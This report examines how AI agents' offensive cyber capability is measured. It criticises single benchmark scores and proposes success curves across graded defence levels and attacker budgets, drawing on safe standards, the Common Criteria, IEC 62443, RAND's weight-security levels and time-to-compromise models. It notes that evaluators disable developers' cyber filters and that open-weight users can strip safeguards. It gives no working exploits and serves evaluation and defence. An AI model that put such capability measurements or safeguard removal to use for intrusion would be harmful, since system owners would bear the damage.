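# Measuring AI offensive cyber capability against graded levels of defence

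## What a single score leaves out

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into, disrupt or take control of computer systems without the owner's permission. AI developers and government institutes test new models for it because the skills that help a company find flaws in its own software would also help a criminal or a hostile state find them in someone else's. They usually publish the result as one number, such as the percentage of test puzzles a model solved. This makes it easy to rank models on the same test, but readers learn much less from it about how a model would perform against a better-defended target, or with more time and money.

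### Agents, flaws and break-ins

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs surrounding software, often called a scaffold, that lets it act. In a cyber test, "agent" means the model and scaffold together, which *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes as a language model with tools, memory and an execution environment. The model typically gets a command line on a test machine, where it runs a program and uses the output to choose its next step. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) found that the match between model and scaffold made a difference of up to 2.6-fold in one type of contest.

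Developers normally release a model with safeguards, meaning the training, filters and access rules that limit what it will do for a user. Testers often switch some of these off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, disables developers' cyber filters to see a model's maximum ability, and according to AISI's *Incident Report* this has been common practice. The resulting score measures how much the model could help an attacker who has got round the safeguards, and ordinary users of the public product would get less help. This difference is smaller for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

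A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that allows an outsider to do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy from the AI testing company Irregular, separates three skills: finding new flaws in code, recognising that a given system has a known flaw, and writing a working exploit. A model can improve at one of these and lag at another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Operating systems and programs also contain defences called exploit mitigations, which make flaws harder to use, so a particular attacker may be unable to exploit a real vulnerability.

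A full intrusion takes more than one exploit. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides it into seven stages: gathering information about the target, getting in, establishing a stable presence, obtaining passwords or other credentials, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines, and reaching the objective, typically control of the whole network. An agent with a 90% chance of success at each of seven independent stages would complete all seven only about 48% of the time. This is a rough estimate, since real attackers can often retry a stage or go around it, but it shows why an agent that is skilled at isolated tasks may not be able to carry out a whole attack.

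### What the tests count

The most common test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, or CTF, borrowed from human hacking competitions. The organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a small, isolated system, and the agent has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. Cybench, a widely used collection, draws its puzzles from four such competitions. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran 39 of them, allowed three submissions per puzzle, repeated everything three times, and averaged first within each puzzle and then across puzzles. The resulting score doesn't show how consistent an agent is. An agent that solves every puzzle one time in three gets 33%, and so does an agent that solves a third of the puzzles every time and the rest never.

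In an attack-and-defence CTF, the agent must protect its own services while attacking an opponent's. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found in 2025 that models that scored around 70% on questions about security knowledge succeeded only 20–40% of the time in these contests.

Other tests start from known flaws in real software. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberGym, in which the agent receives a whole software project, with no label on the vulnerable part, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. In ExploitGym, the agent is given the triggering input and must produce a working exploit. Siddik reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of the 898 cases (about 17%) and GPT-5.5 in 120 (about 13%).

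A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks and defences. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Because few agents finish, testers usually report the average number of steps completed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, while the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. Its average of 22 therefore combines three complete takeovers with seven attempts that, on average, got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6.

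Another kind of score expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates, for instance, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, given a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task. This measure at least relates success to difficulty, but it defines difficulty as human working time, and a task may take a long time because it is laborious rather than because the target is well defended.

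Researchers generally warn against comparing percentages from different benchmarks. For example, one model's score varied widely with the set of targets. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of figures published by OpenAI, gives that model 100% on ExploitBench, 39% on a version of the same test rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

### Success at a given defence, for a given budget

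Most of these tests use weakly defended targets, as the testers acknowledge. AISI's early ranges had no active defenders (people or programs that watch a system during an attack and respond) and none of the defensive tools many companies run. Agents were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer assesses its own model, similarly says that a strong CTF result is necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world danger, partly because CTFs include no hardened real-world targets.

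Undefended tests also become less useful as models improve. AISI expected them to stop distinguishing between the most capable models, and has since built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a network with stronger security controls in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), however, reports that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The findings are compatible, presumably because "stronger controls" and "fully hardened" are different amounts of defence, but without a common scale it is hard to say how much they differ.

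Let *d* be the defence level, one step on an ordered scale of defences, which a test holds fixed while the agent attacks. Let *b* be the attacker's budget of time, tokens, money, attempts and outside help. The probability that the attack succeeds is *p*(*d*, *b*). Plotting *p* against *d* for a fixed *b* gives a success curve, which should fall as the defence gets stronger. The agent's 50% defence level is the level at which this curve crosses one half.

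A benchmark score is an average of *p* over the defences the benchmark's designers built. If a share *w*(*d*) of the tasks sits at level *d*, the expected score is the sum of *w*(*d*) × *p*(*d*, *b*) over all levels. The designers seldom choose these shares with defence in mind, and readers usually cannot work them out.

A hypothetical example shows what a single score can leave out. Suppose a test has five defence levels with the same number of tasks at each, and two agents each attempt every task once.

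| Defence level | 1 (weakest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (strongest) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| Agent B | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

Both agents score 50%. Agent A almost always succeeds against weak defences and almost never against strong ones. Agent B is mediocre at every level, but it still beats the strongest defence three times in ten. Both agents also have a 50% defence level of 3, where their curves cross, so that figure would not distinguish them either.

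Changing the share of tasks at each level can reverse the ranking of the same two agents. If 40% of the tasks are at level 1, 40% at level 2 and 20% at level 3, agent A scores 88% and agent B 62%. If 20% are at level 3, 40% at level 4 and 40% at level 5, agent A scores 12% and agent B 38%.

The number of attempts allowed matters as much. Suppose each agent can try every task ten times and needs to succeed only once, a measure called pass@10. If the attempts are independent, agent A's average over the original five levels rises to 68% and agent B's to 99%, because ten tries at a 30% success rate almost always include a success, while ten tries at 0% never do. In practice, an agent tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller. Low success rates still matter, since attackers can tolerate failed attempts. Zhuo and colleagues argue that when each attempt is cheap and there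 are thousands of possible victims, a small success rate is enough to make a profit.

Most published scores don't help determine how often real agents' curves cross. AISI's *More compute, more capability* provides some indirect evidence that a higher average does not mean better results throughout. It reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Those tasks are not sorted by strength of defence, so the finding shows only that crossing curves are plausible. The paper also treats capability as a curve over computing effort, which is the *b* in *p*(*d*, *b*). About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more.

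Tests of defenders have the same problem in reverse. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a benchmark for programs that defend a simulated network. In the audit, one defending program averaged about −104 points against one attacker and about −1,116 against another (scores nearer zero are better). A single score for that program would depend mostly on which attacker the benchmark used.

### Three meanings of defender effort

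The term *d*, defender effort, is also ambiguous, because people have at least three ways of counting what someone puts into defence.

One way to grade defences is to count the controls in place, such as security updates, exploit mitigations, restrictions on who can log in to what, and barriers between parts of a network. This suits a laboratory, because a tester can build the same network several times, adding protections each time.

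Another way to grade defence is to count the money or staff hours spent on it. Company boards and government departments make decisions about these quantities, but spending is only loosely related to the state of the network, so two organisations with equal budgets can differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. For example, switching on a protection that comes with the operating system may cost almost nothing and stop an attack that an expensive, badly configured product would miss.

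Effort can also mean how quickly a defender notices an intrusion and responds to it. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists mean time to detect and mean time to respond among the measures used for security agents. Unlike the other two kinds of effort, speed matters only relative to the attack. A team that needs an hour to disconnect a compromised machine can't stop an agent that finishes in ten minutes, but may completely stop one that needs a day. Speed also affects how long the agent has to work, since a defender who intervenes after two hours cuts a tester's 20-hour allowance to a tenth.

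An agent's curve could be nearly flat on one of these scales and steep on another. Adding controls might barely slow an agent that a quick defender would stop at once. Another agent might work fast enough to outrun any defender but fail against a single well-chosen mitigation. A statement that success falls by half "at high defence" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester says which kind of effort varied and what happened to the other two. In a range with no defender, for example, the builders can vary the number of controls but not the speed of response.

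Measuring a success curve takes more work than producing a single score. Testers need a scale of defence, several versions of the same target, a stated budget, and enough attempts at each level to estimate the probability of success. The extra work is justified only if developers, governments and defenders would learn enough from the curve about what AI agents can attack.

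## How the strength of a defence can be graded

Standards bodies graded defences long before anyone tested AI agents, and their scales are natural candidates for the horizontal axis of a success curve. Some scales grade a defence by how long it held out in a test, others by the attacker it should stop or by what the defender must install. A system can rank high on one scale and low on another.

### Safes and minutes of resistance

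Safe makers and insurers grade defences most directly, by how long a safe resists a given means of attack. The American standard UL 687, published as ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), sorts safes into classes such as TL-15, TL-30 and TXTL-60X6. The letters indicate the means of attack (TL for tools, TR for torches, TX for torches and explosives), and the number gives the minutes of resistance. Testers attack only the door and front face unless the class name ends in X6, in which case they also attack the body of the safe.

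A higher class can require a safe to resist more tools and to hold out for longer. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, a TL-15 safe must resist hand tools, drills and other portable electric tools for 15 minutes. A TL-30 safe must resist a longer list of tools, including power saws and abrasive cutting wheels, for 30 minutes. A safe fails if the testers open the door or cut a hole of six square inches through it. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary takes far longer, according to Safe and Vault Store, another seller.

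The European standard EN 1143-1, which Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) adopts almost word for word, turns time and tools into one number. For each test attack, the laboratory calculates

*V* = (*t* × *c*) + *B*

where *V* is the safe's resistance value in "resistance units", *t* is the total minutes of tool use, *c* is the highest coefficient among the tools used, and *B* is the sum of fixed "basic values" for all of them. A tool's coefficient reflects the noise, smoke and other effects that might give the burglar away. Its basic value reflects how hard it is to obtain, carry and use.

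A hypothetical attack that lasts eight minutes, with a coefficient of 5 and basic values totalling 14, gives a resistance value of 8 × 5 + 14 = 54 units. A grade II safe must reach 50 units before testers can make a hole about 12 centimetres across, and 80 before they gain complete access. If this attack produced the smaller hole, the safe would keep its grade. If the same attack took one minute less, the value would be 49 units and the safe would fail.

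The testers first study the safe's drawings and choose the attack they expect to give the lowest resistance value. A grade therefore measures how well the safe resisted a well-informed team using the permitted tools, and it depends on the team's skill and the tools available at the time. A better saw lowers the resistance of every safe already sold, and a more capable AI agent could do the same to existing software.

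A burglar must spend the time again on each safe, but an attacker who has worked out how to exploit a program can often reuse the method on every copy with little extra effort. A rating in minutes for software would therefore have to measure the first break-in separately from later ones.

Designers have nevertheless written requirements of this kind for computer systems. Sanders gives one for a system that passes messages between programs. The system had to keep all its critical functions running under sustained attack by a "Class-A" red team (people who attack a system to test it) that had three months to plan. It also had to stop 95% of attacks from reaching their objectives for 12 hours. This comes close to specifying one point on a success curve, with a 5% success rate for a 12-hour attack.

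### Points for the difficulty of an attack

The Common Criteria, an international standard under which governments certify products such as smart cards and firewalls, measures the difficulty of an attack in points. An evaluator at an independent laboratory looks for ways to attack the product and rates each attack on five factors. The points below come from version 3.1 of the standard's evaluation manual (2017). The last column shows the scores for a hypothetical attack on a device that encrypts network traffic.

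| Factor | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 | Three weeks: 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several kinds of expert 8 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 | Moderate: 4 |
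| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; custom-built 7; several kinds of custom-built 9 | Specialised: 4 |

Elapsed time includes working out the attack and carrying it out. Knowledge of the target ranges from published information to designs that only a few of the developer's staff may see. The window of opportunity is the access the attacker needs, such as how long they must have the device or how many samples they need.

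The example scores 21 points. The manual calls an attack "basic" if it scores up to 9, "enhanced-basic" from 10 to 13, "moderate" from 14 to 19, "high" from 20 to 24 and "beyond high" from 25. Only an attacker with high potential could carry out this attack, so the device resists attackers of moderate potential, provided the evaluator finds no easier way in. The device would fail at every level if even one workable attack scored 9 or less.

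Suppose an AI agent let a proficient user finish the same attack within a week. The score for time would fall from 4 points to 1 and the score for expertise from 6 to 3, for a total of 15. The device's rating would drop one band even though the device had not changed.

Adding the points also treats the factors as interchangeable. A layman who works for more than six months and needs nothing else scores 19, and so does a team of experts in different fields who finish within a day using the developer's most closely guarded designs (8 + 11). An agent that can work cheaply for long periods might manage the first attack but be unable to start the second.

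### Levels defined by the attacker

IEC 62443, a family of standards for the control systems that run factories, power stations and waterworks, grades protection by the kind of attacker it is meant to withstand. Plant owners use its security levels to state what protection they need, and equipment makers use them to state what a product can provide. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple methods, few resources, general skills and low motivation. Level 3 assumes sophisticated methods, moderate resources and specific knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 assumes more resources and stronger motivation than level 3.

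Higher levels generally have more requirements. At level 1, for example, the system must identify and authenticate its human users. Level 2 adds a unique identity for each user. Level 3 adds multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, for connections from untrusted networks, and level 4 extends this to all networks. The standard has seven groups of requirements, including data confidentiality and timely response to events. A plant can reach a different level in each group, so its full rating consists of seven numbers.

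Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND. A model's weights are its learned parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The report defines five security levels by the class of attacker that each should probably be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate scale of one operation |
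|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-level institutions, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable institutions, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

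The lower levels rely largely on ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor authentication and installing software updates promptly. Level 3 also tightly limits which people and systems can access the weights. Level 5 requires measures such as isolated networks and specialised hardware, some of which still needed research in 2024.

These labels help an organisation decide how much protection to buy, and some AI companies refer to the RAND levels in their safety policies. They are close to circular as a scale for testing agents. If an agent breaks into a level 3 system, either it matches a criminal group or the level 3 measures are weaker than their label implies, and the result alone doesn't show which. A tester also couldn't reproduce a whole level in a simulated network, since some measures involve vetting staff and guarding buildings.

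### Measuring the defender's effort directly

Dollars and staff hours have a true zero and equal units, so a tester can say that one defence took twice as many hours as another. Numbered levels don't support such ratios, so the tester cannot say that level 4 is twice as strong as level 2. Spending is only a loose guide to protection, however, and *Addressing Both Sides of the Cybersecurity Equation* warns that a costly new defence may give attackers more targets.

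Time to patch, the delay before a defender repairs a known flaw, is closer to what an attacker encounters. Lippmann and Riordan (2016) modelled its effect in *Threat-Based Risk Assessment for Enterprise Networks*. If attackers probe a server at random times, every Δ days on average, the probability that they find a flaw that stays open for *w* days is 1 − e^(−*w*/Δ). If they probe every 30 days on average, they have about a 15% chance of finding a flaw that stays open for 5 days and about a 63% chance of finding one that stays open for 30 days.

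Lippmann and Riordan also simulated a year of web browsing on 100 computers, using the flaws announced in the Firefox browser in 2012. Attackers compromised an expected 4.9 computers when the simulated company installed updates every 5 days, and 98.6 when it installed them every 30 days. Some of the assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that each user visited an infected website once every 30 days. But the simulation also assumed that attackers needed a week to turn each announced flaw into a working exploit, which probably explains much of the success of the 5-day policy. Against an agent that needed only a day, the same policy could leave a computer exposed for up to four days after an announcement. A patching time therefore specifies the defender's effort, but the protection it provides depends on how quickly attackers can produce exploits.

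Counting controls is easier still, but different controls protect against different threats. Lippmann and Riordan match nine threats to a widely used list of 20 critical controls. They list only continuous checking and repair of vulnerabilities against the exploitation of known software flaws. Against insider attacks they list four others, including staff training and account monitoring. An organisation that never patches its software could therefore still score 19 out of 20 on a count of controls.

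### Whether defences form a single order

A set of levels is nested if each level contains everything in the level below and adds something. The login requirements of IEC 62443 are nested, and so are the tool categories in the European safe standard, where category B includes every tool in category A, and so on upwards. Nesting is a reason to expect a higher level to be at least as strong as the one below, because the attacker faces all the same obstacles and at least one more.

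Nesting the levels of defence doesn't make the scale unique. Suppose a network has five possible controls, each either on or off. (Testers can treat the protections built into software the same way.) A nested scale, which starts with no controls and adds them one at a time, includes only six of the 32 possible combinations. The controls can be added in 120 different orders, and each order gives its own success curve. All 120 curves start and finish at the same points, but one may fall steeply at the first step while another barely falls until the last.

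When neither of two defences includes all of the other's controls, which one is stronger can depend on the attacker. For example, one network might have fully updated software but no internal barriers, while another has old software but strict barriers between its parts. An attacker with a stolen password might move freely through the first network but get stuck in the second. An attacker who has no password but is good at exploiting known flaws might find no way into the first network, yet break through the second's outdated barriers one by one.

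The European safe standard keeps some attacks off the main scale and marks resistance to them separately: EX for explosives, CD for core drilling, and GAS for gas attacks on cash machines. A grade V safe doesn't necessarily have the EX mark, so buyers who worry about explosives have to check for it.

*Measuring and Improving the Effectiveness of Defense in Depth Postures* (Mell, Shook and Harang, 2016) similarly divides layered defence into depth, width and strength. The paper maps the routes an attacker could take through a network and gives each kind of weakness a colour. Depth is the smallest number of colours on any route to the target, and width is the smallest number of colours a defender would have to remove to cut every route. A network can improve on one measure without improving on the other. Both are NP-hard to calculate, so exact answers can take too long for large networks, and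 the paper uses approximations instead.

Even in a nested set, adding a control can weaken the defence, because controls can interfere with each other. In *Defining a Model for Defense-In-Depth*, Sullivan and Locasto ran two commercial antivirus products on the same computer and exposed it to standard test files. On average, the pairing caused protection to fail in about 25% of the tests. Antivirus products are notorious for working badly together, so this is probably an extreme case.

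### Do extra layers make the attacker work harder?

In theory, each added layer makes a defence much stronger. *Defense in Depth* (2019) models a "blockade", in which the attacker must get past every layer. Suppose each layer lets through one attack in ten, independently of the others. An attack on three layers then succeeds one time in 1,000, and if 1,000 independent attackers try, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. A fourth layer cuts that chance to about 10%, and it would take ten times as many attackers to bring it back to 63%. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) likewise concludes that, for AI-driven attacks, small increases in the number or quality of layers may offset exponential growth in the number of independent attackers.

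The calculation is valid only if the layers are independent and the attacker has to face all of them. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested layered defences around the turn of the century. According to *Lessons learned in using live red teams in IA experiments* (2003), two of its programmes had run over a dozen laboratory experiments with live red teams since April 1999. Kewley and Bouchard explain in *DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary* (2001) that the red team usually played a well-resourced adversary, such as a foreign intelligence agency.

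*Layering Boundary Protections* (Johnson and Benzinger, 2000) describes an experiment in which researchers built a system's boundary protection in layers. The results tended to support the hypothesis that layers have a cumulative effect against outside attacks. However, attackers could often go around or avoid the layers, and Johnson and Benzinger considered the data only limited support for the hypothesis.

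In *Observations on the Effects of Defense in Depth on Adversary Behavior in Cyber Warfare*, Kewley and Lowry (2001) concluded from the DARPA work that extra layers don't reliably increase the attacker's work, because depth against one kind of attack is of little use if another kind remains open. Ray Parks, who took part in the experiments, said that "Depth without Breadth is useless." In remarks quoted in Newstrom's 2002 mailing-list post *Re: Thinking about Security rules*, Parks said that the attackers had got through by attacking each layer in a different way, and that layered defences can be weaker than single ones because administrators neglect a protection when they think another layer is providing it. His account is an informal recollection without data, but it is consistent with the routes around the layers that Johnson and Benzinger reported.

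The experiments don't show how much work a typical layer adds. In *Characterizing Effects on the Cyber Adversary*, Bodeau and Graubart (2013) judged that "red team work factor", an early measure of attackers' effort, was too vague for good comparisons. They also found results hard to combine across experiments, mainly because each experiment assumed a different environment. It is safest to count a layer as a step up in defence only if it lies across every practical route to the target.

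### What a set of levels needs

For a success curve, each level of defence should be a configuration that another tester could build, described by its controls, settings and response times. It should not be defined by the attackers it is meant to stop, because the purpose of the test is to find out which attackers it stops. The level should also exclude the budget of the agent under test. The Common Criteria and the European standard for safes both include the attacker's time and equipment in their scores. This is reasonable for certifying a product, but on a success curve it would mix the defence level *d* with the budget *b*, so giving the agent more time would seem to weaken the defence.

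Each level should, where possible, include all the protections of the level below it, and testers should fix the order of the levels before seeing how any agent performs. Protections that differ in kind need separate curves, just as safe ratings mark resistance to explosives separately. Testers should then check the order with several different attackers, including humans. If a skilled team finds level 4 easier than level 3, the control added at level 4 has probably interfered with another part of the defence.

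The target and the goal need to stay the same from level to level. Comparing separately built ranges, such as AISI's earlier ranges and its harder ones, mixes the effect of stronger controls with the effects of different layouts, software and attack lengths. Testers also need to know whether the goal can still be reached at the top level, because if it can't, every agent will score zero there, however capable.

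These conditions are enough to say that one level is stronger than another, but not by how much. In the European safe standard, the requirement for complete access rises by 20 units between grades 0 and I and by 300 between grades IX and X. The budgets of RAND's attackers rise tenfold at some steps and a hundredfold at others. If a chart spaces such levels evenly, the steepness of the curve partly depends on where the designers set the levels. If an agent's success rate crosses 50% between levels 3 and 4, its 50% defence level is somewhere between those two configurations, and calling it 3.5 adds no information. To measure the distance between levels, testers would need a unit such as the hours that the same team of human experts takes to break in at each level.

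## Models of the time needed to break in

Time-to-compromise is the time an attacker of given skill needs to break into a given system. It could be used to measure the differences between defence levels, for example by showing that one configuration takes three days longer to break into than another. Hiring human teams to attack every configuration is expensive, so researchers have built models that estimate the time from facts about the system and the attacker.

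### Student attackers and their three phases

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, proposed that an attack has three phases, based on data from experiments in which students attacked a computer system. In the learning phase the attacker seldom succeeds, and Jonsson and Olovsson (1996), in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, attributed any early breach to luck. Success is much more likely in the standard attack phase, then becomes less likely in the innovative phase, presumably because the attacker has run out of known methods and has to invent new ones.

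Within the standard phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution. If the average time is *T*, the probability of a breach within time *t* is

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

Lippmann and Riordan's formula for patching delays has the same form. The distribution is memoryless, so an attacker who has worked three hours without success is no closer to a breach than one who has just started. Engineers use the same distribution for components that fail at random, and Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that the methods of reliability engineering might therefore work for security.

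In an earlier pilot experiment, described in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) let final-year computer engineering students attack 22 workstations and a file server that other people were using as normal. The students had ordinary user accounts, and the researchers planted no extra flaws. Olovsson and colleagues argued that elapsed time was the wrong measure, since a system may survive for years because nobody attacks it. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, including working time, skill, money and other resources. Among other things, they still hoped to find out how to combine these into one number.

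### The McQueen model

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory wanted to know how much a set of security improvements had helped an industrial control system. Their model, described in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005), estimates the average time to break into one machine from the number of known flaws an attacker can see on it and the attacker's skill. The model has three processes, each with its own probability and average duration.

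In the first process, the attacker already has an exploit for one of the machine's flaws. Suppose the machine has *v* known flaws out of *k* known in all software, and the attacker has *m* exploits spread evenly at random over those *k*. Each exploit misses the machine's flaws with probability 1 − *v*/*k*. All of them miss with probability (1 − *v*/*k*)^*m*, which is close to e^(−*vm*/*k*). The probability that the attacker has at least one suitable exploit is therefore

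*P*₁ = 1 − e^(−*vm*/*k*)

McQueen and colleagues set *k* at 9,447, the number of separate flaws in the public ICAT database. They assumed a novice had 50 exploits because Metasploit, a website of ready-made exploits, had 50 that were trivial to use. They guessed the figures for the other skill levels (150, 250 and 450), which they incorrectly describe as growing exponentially.

McQueen and colleagues "somewhat arbitrarily" set the average duration of this process, *t*₁, at one eight-hour working day for every skill level. One of their sources suggested that preparing a serious attack takes a few days, while Jonsson's experiments suggested that two amateurs could break in after about four hours, or eight hours of combined work.

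In the second process, the machine has known flaws but the attacker has no exploit ready. The attacker picks a flaw at random, tries to find or write an exploit for it, and moves on to another if that fails. Each try takes 5.8 days, which a 2004 report by the security company Symantec gave as the average delay between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of exploit code.

The number of tries depends on *f*, the share of flaws that an attacker of a given skill level can exploit. To estimate *f*, an expert on the team judged that, of 20 flaws from the database, a novice could exploit 3, a beginner 6, an intermediate attacker 11 and an expert attacker all 20.

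Let *a* = *fv* be the number of usable flaws on the machine. The first try succeeds with probability *a*/*v*. The second is needed and succeeds with probability (*v* − *a*)/*v* × *a*/(*v* − 1), and so on down the list. Multiplying each try's number by its probability and adding the results gives the expected number of tries. When *a* is a whole number, the sum simplifies to

*N* = (*v* + 1)/(*a* + 1)

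With 11 flaws, two of them usable, the attacker needs 12/3 = 4 tries on average. The average duration of the second process is *t*₂ = 5.8 × *N* days. The process fails if the attacker can exploit none of the flaws, which has probability *u* = (1 − *f*)^*v*.

In the third process, the attacker waits for someone to discover a new flaw, or looks for one. From published data on operating systems, McQueen and colleagues estimated that a new flaw appears every 30.42 days. Only a share *f* of new flaws is usable, so the attacker needs 1/*f* of them on average. The model subtracts half an interval because the attacker starts partway between two discoveries, and adds 5.8 days for the exploit:

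*t*₃ = (1/*f* − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8

| Skill | Exploits at hand (*m*) | Share of flaws usable (*f*) | Average wait for a new way in (*t*₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% | 193 days |
| Beginner | 150 | 30% | 92 days |
| Intermediate | 250 | 55% | 46 days |
| Expert | 450 | 100% | 21 days |

The expected time-to-compromise is the average of the three durations, weighted by their probabilities:

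*T* = *P*₁*t*₁ + (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *u*)*t*₂ + (1 − *P*₁)*u* *t*₃

The third process runs continuously alongside the other two, but the formula counts it only when they fail. McQueen and colleagues considered this a good approximation because new flaws usually take much longer to arrive.

### A novice and an expert attack the same machine

The most vulnerable machine in the control system had 19 known flaws that would give an attacker full control. A novice has a 9.6% chance of holding a suitable exploit for it. On average 2.85 of the flaws are usable, so the second process takes 20/3.85 = 5.2 tries, or 30.1 days. If none is usable, which has a 4.6% chance, the novice waits 193.4 days. The three terms of the formula are 0.1, 26.0 and 8.0 days, for a total of about 34 days.

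An expert has a 60% chance of already having a suitable exploit and can otherwise write one on the first try. The expected time is 0.6 + 2.3 = 2.9 days.

The security improvements reduced the number of flaws on this machine to 11, which raises the expert's time to 3.8 days and the novice's to about 51 days. The novice's increase comes entirely from waiting. With fewer flaws to choose from, the chance that none is usable rises from 5% to 17%. The waiting time, which is the third term of the formula, therefore grows from 8 days to 31, while the second term falls from 26 days to about 21.

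The table extends the calculation to five levels of defence and converts each average break-in time into the chance of success within five days, assuming break-in times are exponentially distributed.

| Known flaws left | Novice: average time | Novice: success within 5 days | Expert: average time | Expert: success within 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 34 days | 14% | 2.9 days | 82% |
| 11 | 51 days | 9% | 3.8 days | 73% |
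| 5 | 94 days | 5% | 4.8 days | 65% |
| 1 | 165 days | 3% | 5.6 days | 59% |
| 0 | 193 days | 3% | 21.0 days | 21% |

Each pair of columns gives a curve against defender effort, measured here as the number of flaws repaired. Repairing 18 of the 19 flaws makes the novice's average time almost five times as long but less than doubles the expert's. Repairing the last flaw nearly quadruples the expert's time and adds about a sixth to the novice's. With a five-day budget, the expert's success rate falls below 50% only when the last known flaw is repaired, while the novice's is below 50% at every level.

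The conversion to probabilities is rough, but it agrees fairly well with the distributions that McQueen and colleagues proposed for the first two processes. Those distributions give an expert facing 19 flaws an 80% chance of success within five days.

For the novice, the paper's chart shows 55.5 days with 19 flaws and 79.1 with 11, which is longer than the formula gives with the paper's printed constants. Calculating *N* and *u* with a usable share of 10% instead of 15% would give about 55 and 79 days, so the chart may be based on an earlier estimate. The chart's figures for the other skill levels are within about 0.2 days of the formula's.

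McQueen and colleagues didn't validate the times and presented them only as an illustration. They also called their assumption that exploits are spread evenly over flaws plainly incorrect, because attackers are more likely to have exploits for widely used software. Repairing one popular flaw may therefore delay an attacker more than repairing several obscure ones, even though the formula gives every flaw equal weight.

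### From one machine to a network

An intruder usually has to get through several stages. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues represented these as a "compromise graph" in *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (2006). Each node is a state the attack can reach, such as ordinary user access or full control of a particular machine. Each arrow gives the expected number of days to get from one node to the next. The attacker starts outside the network, and the target is the device that operates physical equipment.

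The time for a route is the sum of the times on its arrows, and the result is the lowest total among the routes. For an expert attacking the original system, the shortest route took one day of reconnaissance, 2.9 days to gain full control of the most vulnerable machine, and two days to learn to operate the equipment, or 5.9 days in total. The improvements lengthened only the middle stage, to 3.8 days, which raised the total to 6.8 days.

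A scan found 154 serious flaws across the original system and 21 across the improved one, a fall of 86%. But the expert's attack took only about 15% longer, because its shortest route ran through the machine that still had the most flaws. A defence scale based on the number of repairs across the whole network would have greatly overstated the improvement.

The improvements also matter less when an attack includes stages that they don't affect. McQueen and colleagues estimated, from a recent project at the laboratory, that a beginner who already had full control of a machine would need another 60 days to learn to operate the equipment. Adding two days to a break-in that takes 13 days makes little difference to an attack that lasts more than 70.

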